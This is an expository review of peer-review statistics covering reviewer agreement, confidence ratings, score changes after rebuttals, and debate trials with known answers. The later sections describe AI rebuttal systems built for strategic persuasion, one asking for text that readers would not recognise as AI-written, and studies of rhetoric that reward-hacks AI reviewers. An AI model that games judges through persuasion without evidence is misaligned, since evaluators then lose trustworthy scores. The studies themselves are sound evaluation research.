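The 2021 experiment had one notable flaw. Some authors put more effort into answering whichever committee had given the higher scores, which could have made the two committees more likely to disagree. In 50 cases they replied only to the more favourable committee. But the conference accepted only two of those papers, so this behaviour can't account for much of the disagreement.

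### Noise, differing standards and missed flaws

Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked what had happened. The chairs answered about 99 of the 203 disputed papers. In 48% of the answers, the chair called the paper a borderline case on which the committees did not really disagree. In 45%, the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7%, the chair thought the other committee had been right. The chairs who answered may have been more diligent than the others and have made better decisions to begin with.

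Their comments describe three situations. Some papers were close to the threshold, and one committee was a little more generous. On others, experts disagreed about how valuable the contribution was or how much its limitations mattered. Sometimes one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or earlier work that had done much the same thing.

The best way to combine verdicts depends on why the reviewers disagree. If a paper is borderline, averaging the verdicts of more reviewers helps. If experts apply different standards, averaging gives a compromise between those standards, and a conference may prefer to choose one. If one reviewer has found a real error in a proof, averaging is a mistake, because approvals from three reviewers who overlooked the error are almost no evidence that the proof is sound.

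Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much of a score other reviewers share. Their model splits each score into three parts:

score = quality of the paper + leniency of the reviewer + this reviewer's own view of this paper

The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After removing differences in leniency, about half of the remaining variance was specific to the individual reviewer. The study calls this half subjective, but it must also include ordinary mistakes. Each reviewer scores a paper only once, so the model cannot separate an unusual opinion from a misread equation.

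The "quality" part has a similar problem, because it includes everything that reviewers have in common. If they all overrate papers with impressive mathematics, the model counts the excess as quality. Cortes and Lawrence warn against treating consistency as correctness. Two committees that accepted papers by number of references would always agree. Cortes and Lawrence also suggest that inconsistent errors may be better than consistent ones, because then no type of paper is always rejected. Inconsistent errors may also be better in AI training, because consistent errors are the ones open to judge hacking.

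Asking judges for their reasons can help explain disagreements that their scores alone do not. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of experts who rated AI responses on mental health, used interviews to separate measurement error from real differences in how the experts understood the task.

### What a low agreement coefficient means

Researchers often summarise agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

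alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is how much scores for the same paper differ, and expected disagreement is how much scores drawn at random from all papers differ. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and an alpha of 0 means two reviewers of the same paper differ as much as two reviewers of different papers. The version for ordered scales gives more weight to larger gaps between scores.

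Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, calculated alpha for 100 papers per conference per year from 2021 to 2025. It ranged from 0.32 to 0.37 at ICLR and from 0.18 to 0.26 at NeurIPS. These values are all far below 0.667, the usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions from a set of ratings.

Raters of AI outputs can agree somewhat more. In *PsyAgent* (2026), three raters chose which they preferred in each of 90 pairs of AI-written dialogues, and their agreement had an alpha of 0.52. If each option won about half the time, two raters agreed on about 76% of pairs, slightly more often than the contractors in Ouyang and colleagues' study.

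Alpha can be low even when the judges are careful, because it compares their disagreement with the spread of all scores. The same judges will have a lower alpha when the items are nearly equal in quality. Vague instructions can also lower it. In *MedTutor* (2026), two radiologists rated the output of an AI teaching system and reached an alpha of 0.661 for its textbook summaries but only 0.048 for its multiple-choice questions. The paper suggests that raters needed more detailed guidelines for judging the questions.

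### How much averaging helps

An average of several scores is more reliable than a single score. If the scores of two reviewers of the same paper have a correlation of r, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k reviewers:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The result is the expected correlation between the averages of two separate panels of that size. Alpha can be a rough estimate of r.

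| Reviewers | NeurIPS (r = 0.24) | ICLR (r = 0.34) | AI dialogues (r = 0.52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The first few extra reviewers help most. At NeurIPS, going from one reviewer per paper to three doubles the reliability, but raising it to 0.9 would take 29 reviewers.

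In the NeurIPS experiments, the average scores of the two committees had a correlation of 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021, slightly above the 0.49 in the table. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that half of a score is particular to the reviewer, which implies a correlation of 0.50 between two individual reviewers. They describe this as consistent with the 0.55 between committees. But a committee's score was an average of at least three reviews, and for averages of three the formula gives a correlation of 0.75. A correlation of 0.55 between averages of three implies only about 0.29 between individual reviewers, so the part particular to the reviewer seems to be larger than half, at least when the other reviewer sits on a different committee.

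*An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.443 for its expert panel, which is below the usual threshold, but a reliability of 0.888 for the same ratings once averaged, which counts as excellent. Averaging explains much of the gap, but the second measure also ignores constant differences in leniency between experts, which lower alpha.

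A reliable average can still be wrong. Here r is the correlation between judges' scores, whereas in the formula for the effective number of judges it is the correlation between their errors. Scores correlate both when judges recognise the same real merits and when they make the same mistakes, and without an answer key we cannot tell how much of r comes from each.

The same doubt applies to AI reviewers. Żurawicki and colleagues added reviews by the language model GPT-5 to the human ones and found that alpha rose slightly at ICLR in all five years, by 0.004 to 0.027. GPT-5 thus agreed with the human reviewers about as well as they agreed with each other. This agreement could reflect the papers' merits or habits that GPT-5 shares with human reviewers. An estimated 10.6% of reviewers at ICLR 2024 used language models to help write their reviews, so some of the human reviews may also be partly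 AI-written. If several reviewers of a paper consult the same model, their errors will be less independent.

### What reviewers mean by confidence

NeurIPS reviewers rate their confidence from 1 to 5. In 2021, a 5 meant that the reviewer was absolutely certain, knew the related work very well and had checked the mathematics and other details carefully. A 3 meant that the reviewer was "fairly confident" but had not checked the details carefully, and a 1 meant an educated guess. The scale therefore combines certainty, expertise and effort in one number, so a reviewer who knows the field but skimmed the proofs has no obvious score to choose.

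Nor is the number a probability, and without known answers nobody can recalibrate it into one.

Confidence also depends on the paper. In the 2014 experiment, the two committees' average confidence scores for the same paper had a correlation of 0.39. Cortes and Lawrence think that clear writing makes reviewers more confident. Another possible reason is that some topics have few experts, so both committees had to rely on people from outside the field. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.39 between averages of three reviewers implies only about 0.18 between two individual reviewers. Most of the variation in individual confidence therefore comes from the reviewer or from chance rather than from the paper.

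Dropping all low-confidence reviews would remove some by poorly informed reviewers, but it would also remove more reviews of obscure or badly written papers than of other papers. If Cortes and Lawrence are right that clear writing makes reviewers more confident, an AI system could make its judges more confident by writing clearly, whether or not its answer was correct.

Some evidence suggests that confidence reflects effort. Reviews that arrived after the 2014 deadline were shorter and about 0.1 points less confident than on-time reviews, though they also gave higher scores. *Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?* (2025) compared confidence scores with what reviewers wrote and called the scores "relatively reliable". But reliable here means that the score matches the text, so a reviewer who is confidently wrong in both would still count as reliable.

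ICLR's reviewers are anonymous, so it is harder to learn from the public record whether senior reviewers are more confident. Conference organisers know who the reviewers are and could check. They could also check whether confident reviewers agree with each other more than unsure ones do. Beygelzimer and colleagues collected the necessary ratings in 2021 but do not report agreement by level of confidence. A fair comparison would use confident and unsure reviewers of the same papers, since reviewers may be both more confident and more likely to agree when a paper is clear.

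### Confidence, decisions and citations

Reviewers' average confidence barely predicts whether a conference will accept a paper. In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) examined 9,549 borderline ICLR papers, those with an average score between 5 and 6. Average confidence was 3.58 for accepted papers and 3.61 for rejected ones. The difference is statistically significant because the sample is so large, but it is far too small to matter.

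Yang, Wei and Pei (2025), in *Paper Copilot*, found much the same across all papers and several years of ICLR. The mix of outcomes hardly changed with reviewers' confidence, while the ratings largely determined the decision. *Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?* reports that higher confidence went with less favourable decisions, possibly because reviewers feel surer when they have found a definite flaw than when they have failed to find one.

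These results do not show that area chairs ignore confidence when they weigh reviews against each other. Suppose two reviewers give a paper an 8 and a 3. If the favourable reviewer's confidence is 5 and the other's is 2, the confidence-weighted average score is 6.6. If the confidence ratings are swapped, it is 4.4. The plain average score is 5.5 and the average confidence is 3.5 in both cases, so one cannot distinguish them by analysing average confidence. One would have to test whether decisions tend to agree with the more confident reviewer.

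Cortes and Lawrence used each paper's citation count seven years later as an outside measure of quality. The table gives correlations with the logarithm of that count.

| Reviewers' average rating | Papers | Correlation with citations |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score | 414 accepted | 0.05 |
| Expected impact | 414 accepted | 0.16 |
| Confidence | 414 accepted | 0.25 |
| Quality score | 680 rejected | 0.22 |

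The quality score largely determined which papers were accepted, but among accepted papers it barely correlated with citations. This may be partly because accepted papers all had fairly high scores, so their scores varied little. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers are better at recognising weak papers than at picking out the best ones.

Confidence predicted citations best, although a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variance. The correlation is between a paper's citations and its reviewers' confidence, whatever scores they gave. If clear papers are both easier to review and more often cited, this correlation would appear even if confident reviewers judged no better than anyone else. The data would support weighting reviewers by confidence only if confident reviewers' scores predicted citations better than the scores of unsure reviewers of the same papers.

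Citation counts are a questionable way to check reviewers' verdicts. They depend on a topic's popularity as well as a paper's quality, and acceptance at a major conference may itself increase them.

### What weighting scores by confidence could gain

When judges give scores instead of votes and their errors are independent, the best weights are inversely proportional to each judge's error variance. Suppose two of a paper's four reviewers are confident and have an error variance of 1, while the other two are unsure and have a variance of 2. An equal average has an error variance of 0.375. Giving the confident reviewers twice the weight lowers it to 0.333, an 11% reduction. Adding half a reviewer to the equally weighted panel would have about the same effect.

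If all four reviewers are equally accurate, with a variance of 1.5, the equal average again has a variance of 0.375. Giving the confident reviewers the same double weight raises it by 11%, to 0.417. Weighting by confidence could therefore increase the variance about as much as it could reduce it, unless somebody has checked that confident reviewers are more accurate.

The program chairs of NeurIPS 2014 corrected scores for leniency but did not use confidence in that correction. Area chairs saw the confidence ratings and could choose to give confident reviews more weight. Researchers could use the duplicated papers to test a formal rule directly, by weighting the first committee's scores by confidence and checking whether the result predicts the second committee's average better than an unweighted average does. The published correlations do not settle whether it would. Even a positive result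 would show only that weighting makes scores more consistent, since both committees might share the same errors.

AI reviewers' confidence ratings are currently less useful than those of human reviewers. Żurawicki and colleagues found that the language models they tested gave high confidence ratings with little variation. If a model rates its confidence at 4 for almost every paper, weighting by confidence changes almost nothing.

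### AI feedback to reviewers at ICLR 2025

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a large experiment that tracked reviewers' confidence as they revised their reviews. The experiment used a system built from five calls to a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5. The system read each selected review along with the paper and privately sent the reviewer suggestions about vague criticisms, possible misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions.

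The researchers randomly selected 22,467 reviews for feedback and left 22,364 as a comparison group. The system sent feedback on 18,946 of the selected reviews; most of the others did not need any. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, versus 9.4% in the comparison group. Two AI researchers, who did not know which version was which, preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases where the reviewer had adopted most of the suggestions.

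Among reviewers who received feedback, those who revised their reviews were more likely to raise their stated confidence than those who did not. They were also more likely to lower their score for the paper's soundness. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that revising made reviewers more confident in their assessments.

That comparison is not randomised, however, because reviewers chose whether to revise. Those who had submitted early revised more often, so the reviewers who revised may have been more engaged from the start. The result is also only just significant at the 5% level, and it comes from a set of tests on five scores. In the randomised comparison, reviewers selected for feedback changed their scores, including confidence, no more than the others did. Since feedback raised the share who revised by only about 17 percentage points, a real effect on confidence could have been too diluted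 to detect.

Even if revising raises confidence, it does not necessarily make the verdict more accurate. Nearly half of the suggestions were requests to make a methodological concern more specific, and few pointed to a misunderstanding. A reviewer who spells out an objection in more detail may become surer of it without checking whether it is true. In one case, a reviewer had asked how a method performed on the language model Llama. The system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to one about Llama 3 with a particular dataset. The reviewer had corrected a mistake about the paper but still had a criticism.

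Reviewers seldom revise their confidence after submitting a review. Yang and colleagues found that during the ICLR 2025 rebuttal period, when authors reply to their reviews, an overall rating changed on 55% of papers, but confidence changed in only about 10–13% of cases. Most confidence ratings in the final record therefore date from before the authors replied, even where the overall rating was revised afterwards.

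## Peer review data on score changes after rebuttals

Reviewers may change their scores after reading the authors' rebuttal and the other reviews. The original and final scores are two verdicts from the same person on the same paper.

Conference platforms often overwrite the original score, so researchers have to save a copy before the rebuttals arrive. Confusing the two scores can distort results. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) describes AI models that predicted a reviewer's score from the text of the review. The model that best predicted the original scores was not the one that best predicted the final scores. In that dataset 29.7% of scores changed after the rebuttal, usually by half a point.

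### How often scores change

Most reviewers keep their original score. The table covers the 2018 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and three years of ICLR. The ACL figures come from *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (Gao, Eger and colleagues, 2019), the ICLR 2022 figures from *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), and the later ICLR figures from Kargaran and colleagues.

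| Conference | Reviews | Raised | Lowered | Average score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2018 (scale of 1 to 6) | 3,870 | 6.3% | 6.4% | 3.17, 3.17 |
| ICLR 2022 (scale of 1 to 10) | 12,863 | 18.0% | 1.4% | 4.92, 5.22 |
| ICLR 2024 (scale of 1 to 10) | 26,878 | 17.4% | 1.3% | 4.86, 5.14 |
| ICLR 2025 (scale of 1 to 10) | 46,353 | 23.1% | 1.4% | 4.78, 5.15 |

*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) collects figures from other conferences. At NeurIPS 2016, 9.8% of scores changed. At the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2020, 43% of reviewers updated their reviews, but this figure does not show how many changed their scores.

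A reviewer may leave a score unchanged without having considered the rebuttal. At ICLR 2025, only about half of the reviewers took part in the discussion with authors. The participation rates that Kargaran and colleagues report imply that about 40% of those who took part raised their scores, compared with 6% of those who did not. Part of this gap probably arises because reviewers who decide to raise a score post a message saying so.

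The conferences differ most in the direction of the changes. At ACL 2018, as many scores fell as rose, while at ICLR 2025, 17 rose for every one that fell. Huang and colleagues suspect that ICLR reviewers feel more pressure because the public can read their reviews. But ICLR authors also revise their papers repeatedly (in 2022, accepted papers averaged 5.4 revisions and rejected ones 3.1), so some scores may have risen because the papers improved.

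### Effects on decisions

Small score changes can matter when many papers are close to the acceptance threshold. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) models acceptance at ICLR 2026 as a cutoff on the average score. If one randomly chosen reviewer changed their score by one step on the rating scale, the decision would flip for about 30% of submissions.

Rebuttals rarely get a paper with low scores accepted. *The effect of rebuttals*, by the organisers of CHI 2020, a conference on human-computer interaction, covers 2,275 papers whose authors replied. The average score rose from 2.63 to 2.79. A paper's average stayed the same in 41% of cases, and it changed by half a point or more for only 183 papers (146 up and 37 down). No paper with a final average below 2.5 was accepted, and only 11 accepted papers had started below that level. Liu and colleagues cite an analysis of ACL 2018 which found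 that rebuttals probably affected the decision on 6.6% of papers.

The estimate for ICLR is higher. Kargaran and colleagues ranked papers by average score before and after the rebuttals. In both 2024 and 2025, nearly 20% of the papers in the top 30% before the rebuttals dropped out of that group afterward. Since ICLR accepts about 30% of papers, they conclude that about 20% of accepted papers probably benefited from score increases after a rebuttal. This estimate is based on rankings, but area chairs do not decide by rank alone.

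It also doesn't show that the papers that moved up were better than those they displaced. The two-committee experiments at NeurIPS suggest that many papers near a threshold are hard to tell apart, so random changes in their scores would also reorder them.

ICLR 2025 accepted 55.7% of papers whose average score rose and 7.8% of those whose average stayed the same. But the papers whose scores rose had started with a higher average, 5.21 against 4.30.

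### What predicts a change

Gao and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict whether a reviewer would raise, lower or keep a score. They gave it the reviewers' scores, measures of the rebuttal (including its length, specificity, politeness and convincingness), or both. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model reached 0.53 with the scores alone, 0.34 with the rebuttal measures alone and 0.54 with both. Always predicting "no change" gives 0.30.

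The strongest predictor was the gap between a reviewer's score and the average of the other reviewers' scores. Reviewers tended to move towards that average, whether they started above or below it. The other reviewers' stated confidence made no significant difference, so reviewers don't seem to have deferred to whoever claimed to be surest. The result is based on only 140 changed scores, and only 31% of authors had agreed to share their rebuttals.

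Huang and colleagues found much the same at ICLR 2022. Given one review whose score rose and one whose score did not, their model correctly identified the one that rose 77.0% of the time using only the reviewers' scores. Adding details of the paper, the text of the exchange and the authors' tactics raised this only to 77.4%.

At ICLR 2024 and 2025, the strongest predictors of score changes after rebuttals were the reviewer's original score and the average of the co-reviewers' scores. Reviewers who gave low scores were more likely to raise them, especially when their co-reviewers had liked the paper. Kargaran and colleagues also had a language model label the tactics in a sample of rebuttals. Clarifications backed by evidence were associated with increases, but so were replies that merely agreed or disagreed, almost as strongly. Vague defences and evasive replies were associated with unchanged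 scores.

Confident reviewers were slightly less likely to raise a score and slightly more likely to lower one. They may have had better reasons for their first verdicts, or they may have been more stubborn.

The average difference between two reviewers' scores for the same paper also shrank, by 10% in 2024 and 9% in 2025. It shrank by more than 40% for papers that ICLR chose for talks, but by only 6–7% for rejected papers. Part of this contrast is a selection effect, because a paper is more likely to earn a talk if all its reviewers end up giving it high scores.

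This convergence can occur without a rise in average scores. Huang and colleagues counted how often two reviewers of a paper were on the same side of the acceptance threshold. This rate rose from 62% to 69% at ICLR 2022 and from 62% to 70% at ACL 2018, although average scores rose only at ICLR.

### A randomised trial of anchoring

Few scores change, possibly because reviewers cling to their first verdicts. This would be anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from an initial value. Liu and colleagues tested for it with 108 computer science researchers, who all had a PhD or were studying for one. In a 30-minute video call, each reviewed the same fake paper about a tool that flags untrustworthy products on shopping websites.

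1. The researchers told participants that the study was about the effect of animated figures on reviews, and randomly assigned 54 people to each of two groups.
2. The control group saw a working animation in which the tool raised a rating from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The other group saw only the first frame, in which the rating rose from 2.21 to 2.23.
3. Everyone scored the paper. The review form also asked for comments on any animated figures, and people who had seen the frozen frame normally answered that there were none.
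4. The experimenter acted surprised at this answer, secretly switched on the animation and asked the participant to reload the page.
5. The participant saw the stronger result and could revise any part of the review.

Blaming a technical fault gave reviewers no reason to punish the authors for a mistake. It also meant everyone in the second group received the same correction, whatever they had criticised. If nobody anchored, the revised scores should match those of the control group.

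| | Original score, frozen figure | Revised score | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The gap in the evaluation score, which covers how well the evidence supports the conclusions, closed completely. The gap in the overall score closed by about three quarters, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Liu and colleagues therefore found no evidence of anchoring.

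The trial had little power to detect anchoring in the overall score. Liu and colleagues planned for at least 100 participants, which they expected to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 points. But the scores varied more than they had assumed. With the observed variances, the detectable difference was about 0.7 points by a standard calculation. Even with the variance they had assumed, it would have been about 0.6, so their original estimate looks optimistic. If nobody had revised the overall score, the gap would have been only 0.52 points, and the trial would probably have missed it.

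The evaluation score gives better evidence. A randomly chosen control score was higher than a randomly chosen original score 64% of the time, counting ties as half. After the revisions, this fell to 49% (95% confidence interval: 38% to 59%). Reviewers clearly responded to the correction, but they might have adjusted somewhat too little.

The 13 least confident reviewers in the second group gave final overall scores about half a point lower than their counterparts in the control group, while the confident reviewers' scores matched those of their counterparts exactly. If this result held in a larger sample, it would mean unsure judges adjust less than they should. With 13 unsure reviewers in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

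More than half of the second group (28 of 54) changed no scores, yet the group as a whole ended up close to the control group. A low rate of change is therefore weak evidence of stubbornness. Most readers may just not think the new information is worth a full point. The trial also left out much of what happens at a conference, since participants had no co-reviewers to agree with and no authors arguing with them.

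### Rival explanations of a raised score

A reviewer who raises a score may have learned something, but there are several other possibilities.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| The rebuttal corrected an error | Reviewers who made the error change their scores and others do not. New readers of the corrected paper agree with the higher score. |
| The reviewer deferred to the group | Scores move towards the other reviewers' average, up or down, whatever the rebuttal contains. The movement stops if reviewers cannot see each other's verdicts. |
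| Regression to the mean | Unusually low scores rise and unusually high ones fall, even without a rebuttal. The overall average stays about the same. |
| Politeness or fatigue | Scores rise with courtesy and with the number of messages, however weak the reply. Specific criticisms and technical scores stay the same. |
| Persuasive writing | A well-written reply raises scores more than a plain one with the same content. |

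Scores can regress to the mean without reviewers changing their minds. An unusually low score is partly bad luck, so if the same reviewer scored the paper again, the second score would probably be closer to the average. The ACL data look much like this. The scores that rose went from an average of 2.65 to 3.76, those that fell went from 4.17 to 3.04, and the two groups were almost equal in size. Regression cannot account for the ICLR data, where the average score rose by about a third of a point.

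The ICLR changes are lopsided partly because authors argue only for higher scores. They point out errors that made a score too low and have no reason to mention flaws the reviewer missed. Even if every increase corrected a real error, the errors in the authors' favour would remain, and the final scores could be too high on average.

There is some direct evidence of deference. In an experiment that Liu and colleagues cite, 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from fictitious co-reviewers. At ICLR, many scores changed within an hour of the reviews' release, mostly upwards, which was too soon for most authors to have written a serious reply. But *The Review Lottery* (2026) cites a large randomised trial that found no sign that whoever opens a discussion has an outsized influence on the result. Reviewers may therefore adjust to one another without deferring to whoever speaks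 first.

The evidence on politeness is mixed. At ICLR 2022, 2.8% of scores rose when authors sent no rebuttal. When they did, 34% rose for the third of rebuttals with the most polite phrases and 14% for the third with the fewest. But longer replies contain more phrases of every kind, and the difference by length was even larger, with 36% of scores rising for the longest third and 9% for the shortest. Authors also have more reason to write a long reply when the reviewer seems open to changing the score. Gao and colleagues, who measured politeness sentence by sentence, found that for borderline papers it made reviewers less likely to lower a score but hardly more likely to raise it. In a sample of replies they rated for quality, the weak ones were usually polite and conceded the criticism, while the strong ones gave specifics and often disagreed.

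If rebuttals mainly corrected technical errors, reviewers would probably change their technical scores too. At ICLR 2025, 72% of reviewers who raised the overall rating changed no other score. Only 12% changed the score for soundness and 7% their confidence. These reviewers may have given way without changing their minds about the details. But soundness is scored on only four levels, and a busy reviewer may update only the score that matters most for the decision.

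### Why the records cannot settle the matter

Suppose 100 reviewers each recommend rejecting a different paper, and 60 of them are wrong. After the rebuttals, 23 switch to acceptance. The conference's records would be identical whether those 23 had been right or wrong, but the effect on accuracy would differ. If all 23 had been wrong, the correction rate is 38%, the misleading rate is zero, and accuracy rises from 40% to 63%. If right and wrong reviewers are equally likely to switch, about 14 switches are corrections and nine are mistakes, so accuracy rises to 45%. If all 23 had been right, accuracy falls to 17%.

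The best predictor of a change is ambiguous for the same reason. A reviewer who misreads a proof that the others understood will probably give a lower score than they do, then move towards their average once corrected. A reviewer who only wants to fit in makes the same move, as does one who found a real flaw that the others missed and then dropped it.

Gao, Eger and colleagues later clarified in *Additional Notes* that their data could not separate the influence of other reviewers' ideas from pressure to match those reviewers' scores. Area chairs often ask reviewers who disagree to seek a consensus, which adds to the pressure.

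The link between evidence-backed replies and higher scores does not settle the question either. Good papers have more good evidence behind them, and a reply can cite evidence that is irrelevant or wrong. Some replies rely on promises. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites an audit of ICLR 2025 which found that authors made an average of 11.8 commitments per paper during the rebuttal and failed to keep about a quarter of them in the final version. Missing experiments were among the most common failures. Such an audit provides some ground truth, because a reviewer who raised a score in return for a promised experiment that never appeared was misled on at least that point.

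### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

New reviewers could help measure how much the revision improved the paper. An organiser would give some of them the original version and others the revised version, without the rebuttal, the earlier reviews or any sign that another version exists. Suppose the original reviewers raise their scores by 0.4 points on average, but new reviewers rate the revised version only 0.1 points above the original. The changes to the paper would then account for only a quarter of the increase. If the new reviewers' ratings also differ by 0.4 points, the original reviewers probably raised their scores by about the right amount. A larger difference would suggest that the original reviewers had anchored on their first scores.

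Authors would need to put their clarifications into the revised paper, or new readers might repeat a misunderstanding that the rebuttal had cleared up. Assuming the variance of 1.53 that Liu and colleagues took from ICLR 2022 scores, the test would need about 600 papers, each with one new reviewer per version, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points. ICLR receives many times that number of papers, so a trial of this size seems feasible.

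Other comparisons would isolate particular explanations:

- Asking some reviewers to score a paper again before they see any replies would measure regression to the mean.
- Hiding the other reviews would remove deference. Gao and colleagues suggest this as a general policy, with the area chair alone weighing the conflicting reviews.
- Showing some reviewers only their colleagues' scores and others only the comments would separate pressure to agree from the effect of ideas.
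- Sending reviewers a plain or a polished version of the same reply would measure the effect of the writing.

None of these comparisons would reveal an error that new and original reviewers share. If a revision makes a paper's flaw harder to spot, both groups may raise their scores by the same amount.

### Rebuttals written by AI

Several research groups have built AI systems that write rebuttals. *Defend* (2026) found that language models working alone struggled to find the faulty parts of a review and answer them with correct, consistent facts. The models did much better when given explicit cues about what was wrong and how to respond.

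Some of these systems are designed to change the reviewer's mind. *RebuttalAgent* (2026) describes its task as strategic persuasion and uses an automated rater to grade replies from unconvincing to excellent. *Paper2Rebuttal* (2026) tells its model to leave placeholders for missing experimental results rather than invent them, but also asks for text that readers would not immediately recognise as AI-written.

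*DRPG (Decompose, Retrieve, Plan, Generate)* (2026) uses a simulated reviewer instructed to raise low scores more readily than high ones. Low scores may therefore rise in this test for reasons unrelated to the quality of the rebuttal. Rewarding a system for higher scores also encourages judge hacking.

AI reviewers make it easier to isolate the effect of persuasion because researchers can control what they read. *When AI reviews science* (2026) describes a test in which an AI reviewer received confident rebuttals that contained no new evidence, so a reviewer that responded only to evidence would not have changed its scores. The AI reviewer raised its score for 81% of papers and lowered none, with an average increase of 0.53 points.

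*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) compares reviews of original papers with reviews of versions whose rhetoric an AI model had changed. Across 42,396 reviews by five models, both the size and the direction of the effect on the overall score depended on the reviewer, so the same rewrite could raise one AI judge's score and lower another's. Neither study shows how human reviewers would respond.

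### The discarded scores of ICLR 2026

ICLR 2026 had to decide what to do with revised review scores that it could no longer trust. On 27 November 2025, during the discussion period, the organisers learned of a bug in their reviewing platform that exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. Someone had already collected and circulated the details of more than 10,000 submissions. ICLR's chairs found that outsiders had harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. People might have known about the bug since 11 November, so any score changed since the discussion began was suspect.

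The ICLR chairs froze the discussion and restored every review and score to its state before the rebuttals. They also gave each paper a new area chair, so that nobody would know whom to pressure. They considered starting again with new reviewers but decided this would take too much work. The new area chairs read the original reviews, the authors' replies and the comments, then judged what the outcome would probably have been if the discussion had run normally.

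ICLR (2026) later reported that the overall relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to earlier years, and took this as a sign that the approach had worked. But that relationship can stay the same even if many individual decisions change. Comparing the final decisions with the discarded scores would show how often the new area chairs, reading the same arguments, agreed with the reviewers who had changed their minds.

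## Debate trials with known answers: accuracy, changes of mind and confidence

In debate trials, researchers choose questions whose answers they already know, so they can tell whether a judge who changed a verdict was correct before the change or after it. They can't tell this from conference records.

Parrish and colleagues ran one of the first trials with people in 2022. According to Carro and colleagues, short debates did not help the judges answer hard questions about a text they had not fully read. Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with debates written by people. Their judges saw only the arguments and the excerpts that debaters chose to reveal. *Arguing for the Truth*, a LessWrong post on AI debate, reports that these judges were significantly more accurate after debate than after consultancy.

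Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters. The models could read a science-fiction story and quote from it, and software marked which quotes were genuine. The 21 judges, whom the researchers had trained and selected from 30 people, could not see the story. They were right 88% of the time after debate and 78% after consultancy, compared with 60% for people who saw no arguments. Judges were better calibrated after debate than after consultancy and, if anything, slightly underconfident. When the researchers dropped all verdicts below a confidence threshold, the remaining verdicts were more accurate for debate than for consultancy at every threshold.

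In these trials a genuine quotation could sometimes settle the question, which made the judge's task easier than it would often be in practice. Comparing accuracy with and without arguments doesn't show how many judges changed their minds, or in which direction.

### Changes of mind in two trials

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested judges with strong prior beliefs. They selected 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics from a pool of 650. Each judge decided whether claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones at blocking aerosols. The language model GPT-4o, which had scientific sources to cite, argued either as two debaters or as a single consultant who defended the right answer about half the time. Judges could ask questions in both formats. The researchers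 kept 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions.

Carro and colleagues instead chose subjects most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, exascale computing and mirror-image molecules. One true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false alternative was that it paid for research into such flights and then decided they were not viable. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both sides. Each judge took part in only one session, so one debate could not influence the verdict on another.

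The counts in the table follow from the percentages in the two papers.

| | COVID-19, debate | COVID-19, consultancy | Technology, debate | Technology, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 448 | 448 | 92 | 80 |
| Right at first | 63.2% | 61.4% | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right afterwards | 70.1% | 60.0% | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Correction rate | 45% (74 of 165) | 46% (79 of 173) | 35% (19 of 54) | 41% (16 of 39) |
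| Misleading rate | 15% (43 of 283) | 31% (85 of 275) | 11% (4 of 38) | 44% (18 of 41) |
| Switched verdicts that ended right | 63% | 48% | 83% | 47% |
| Unchanged verdicts that were right | 73% | 67% | 49% | 50% |

In both trials, debate did better than consultancy because far fewer judges gave up a right answer. It did not correct more of the judges who started out wrong.

A likely reason is that a consultant's false argument goes unanswered. In consultancy, about half the judges who start out right hear only the case for the wrong answer. In debate, they all hear that case, but they also hear a reply. Judges who start out wrong likewise all hear the case for the right answer in debate, along with an opponent's attack on it. If replies worked equally well for both sides, debate should have changed both rates similarly. It lowered the misleading rate much more, which suggests that true arguments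 had some advantage over false ones.

Rahman and colleagues' consultancy results show a smaller advantage of the same kind. Judges who were wrong switched 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer, while judges who were right switched 51% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. These judges could evidently detect some false arguments without an opponent's help.

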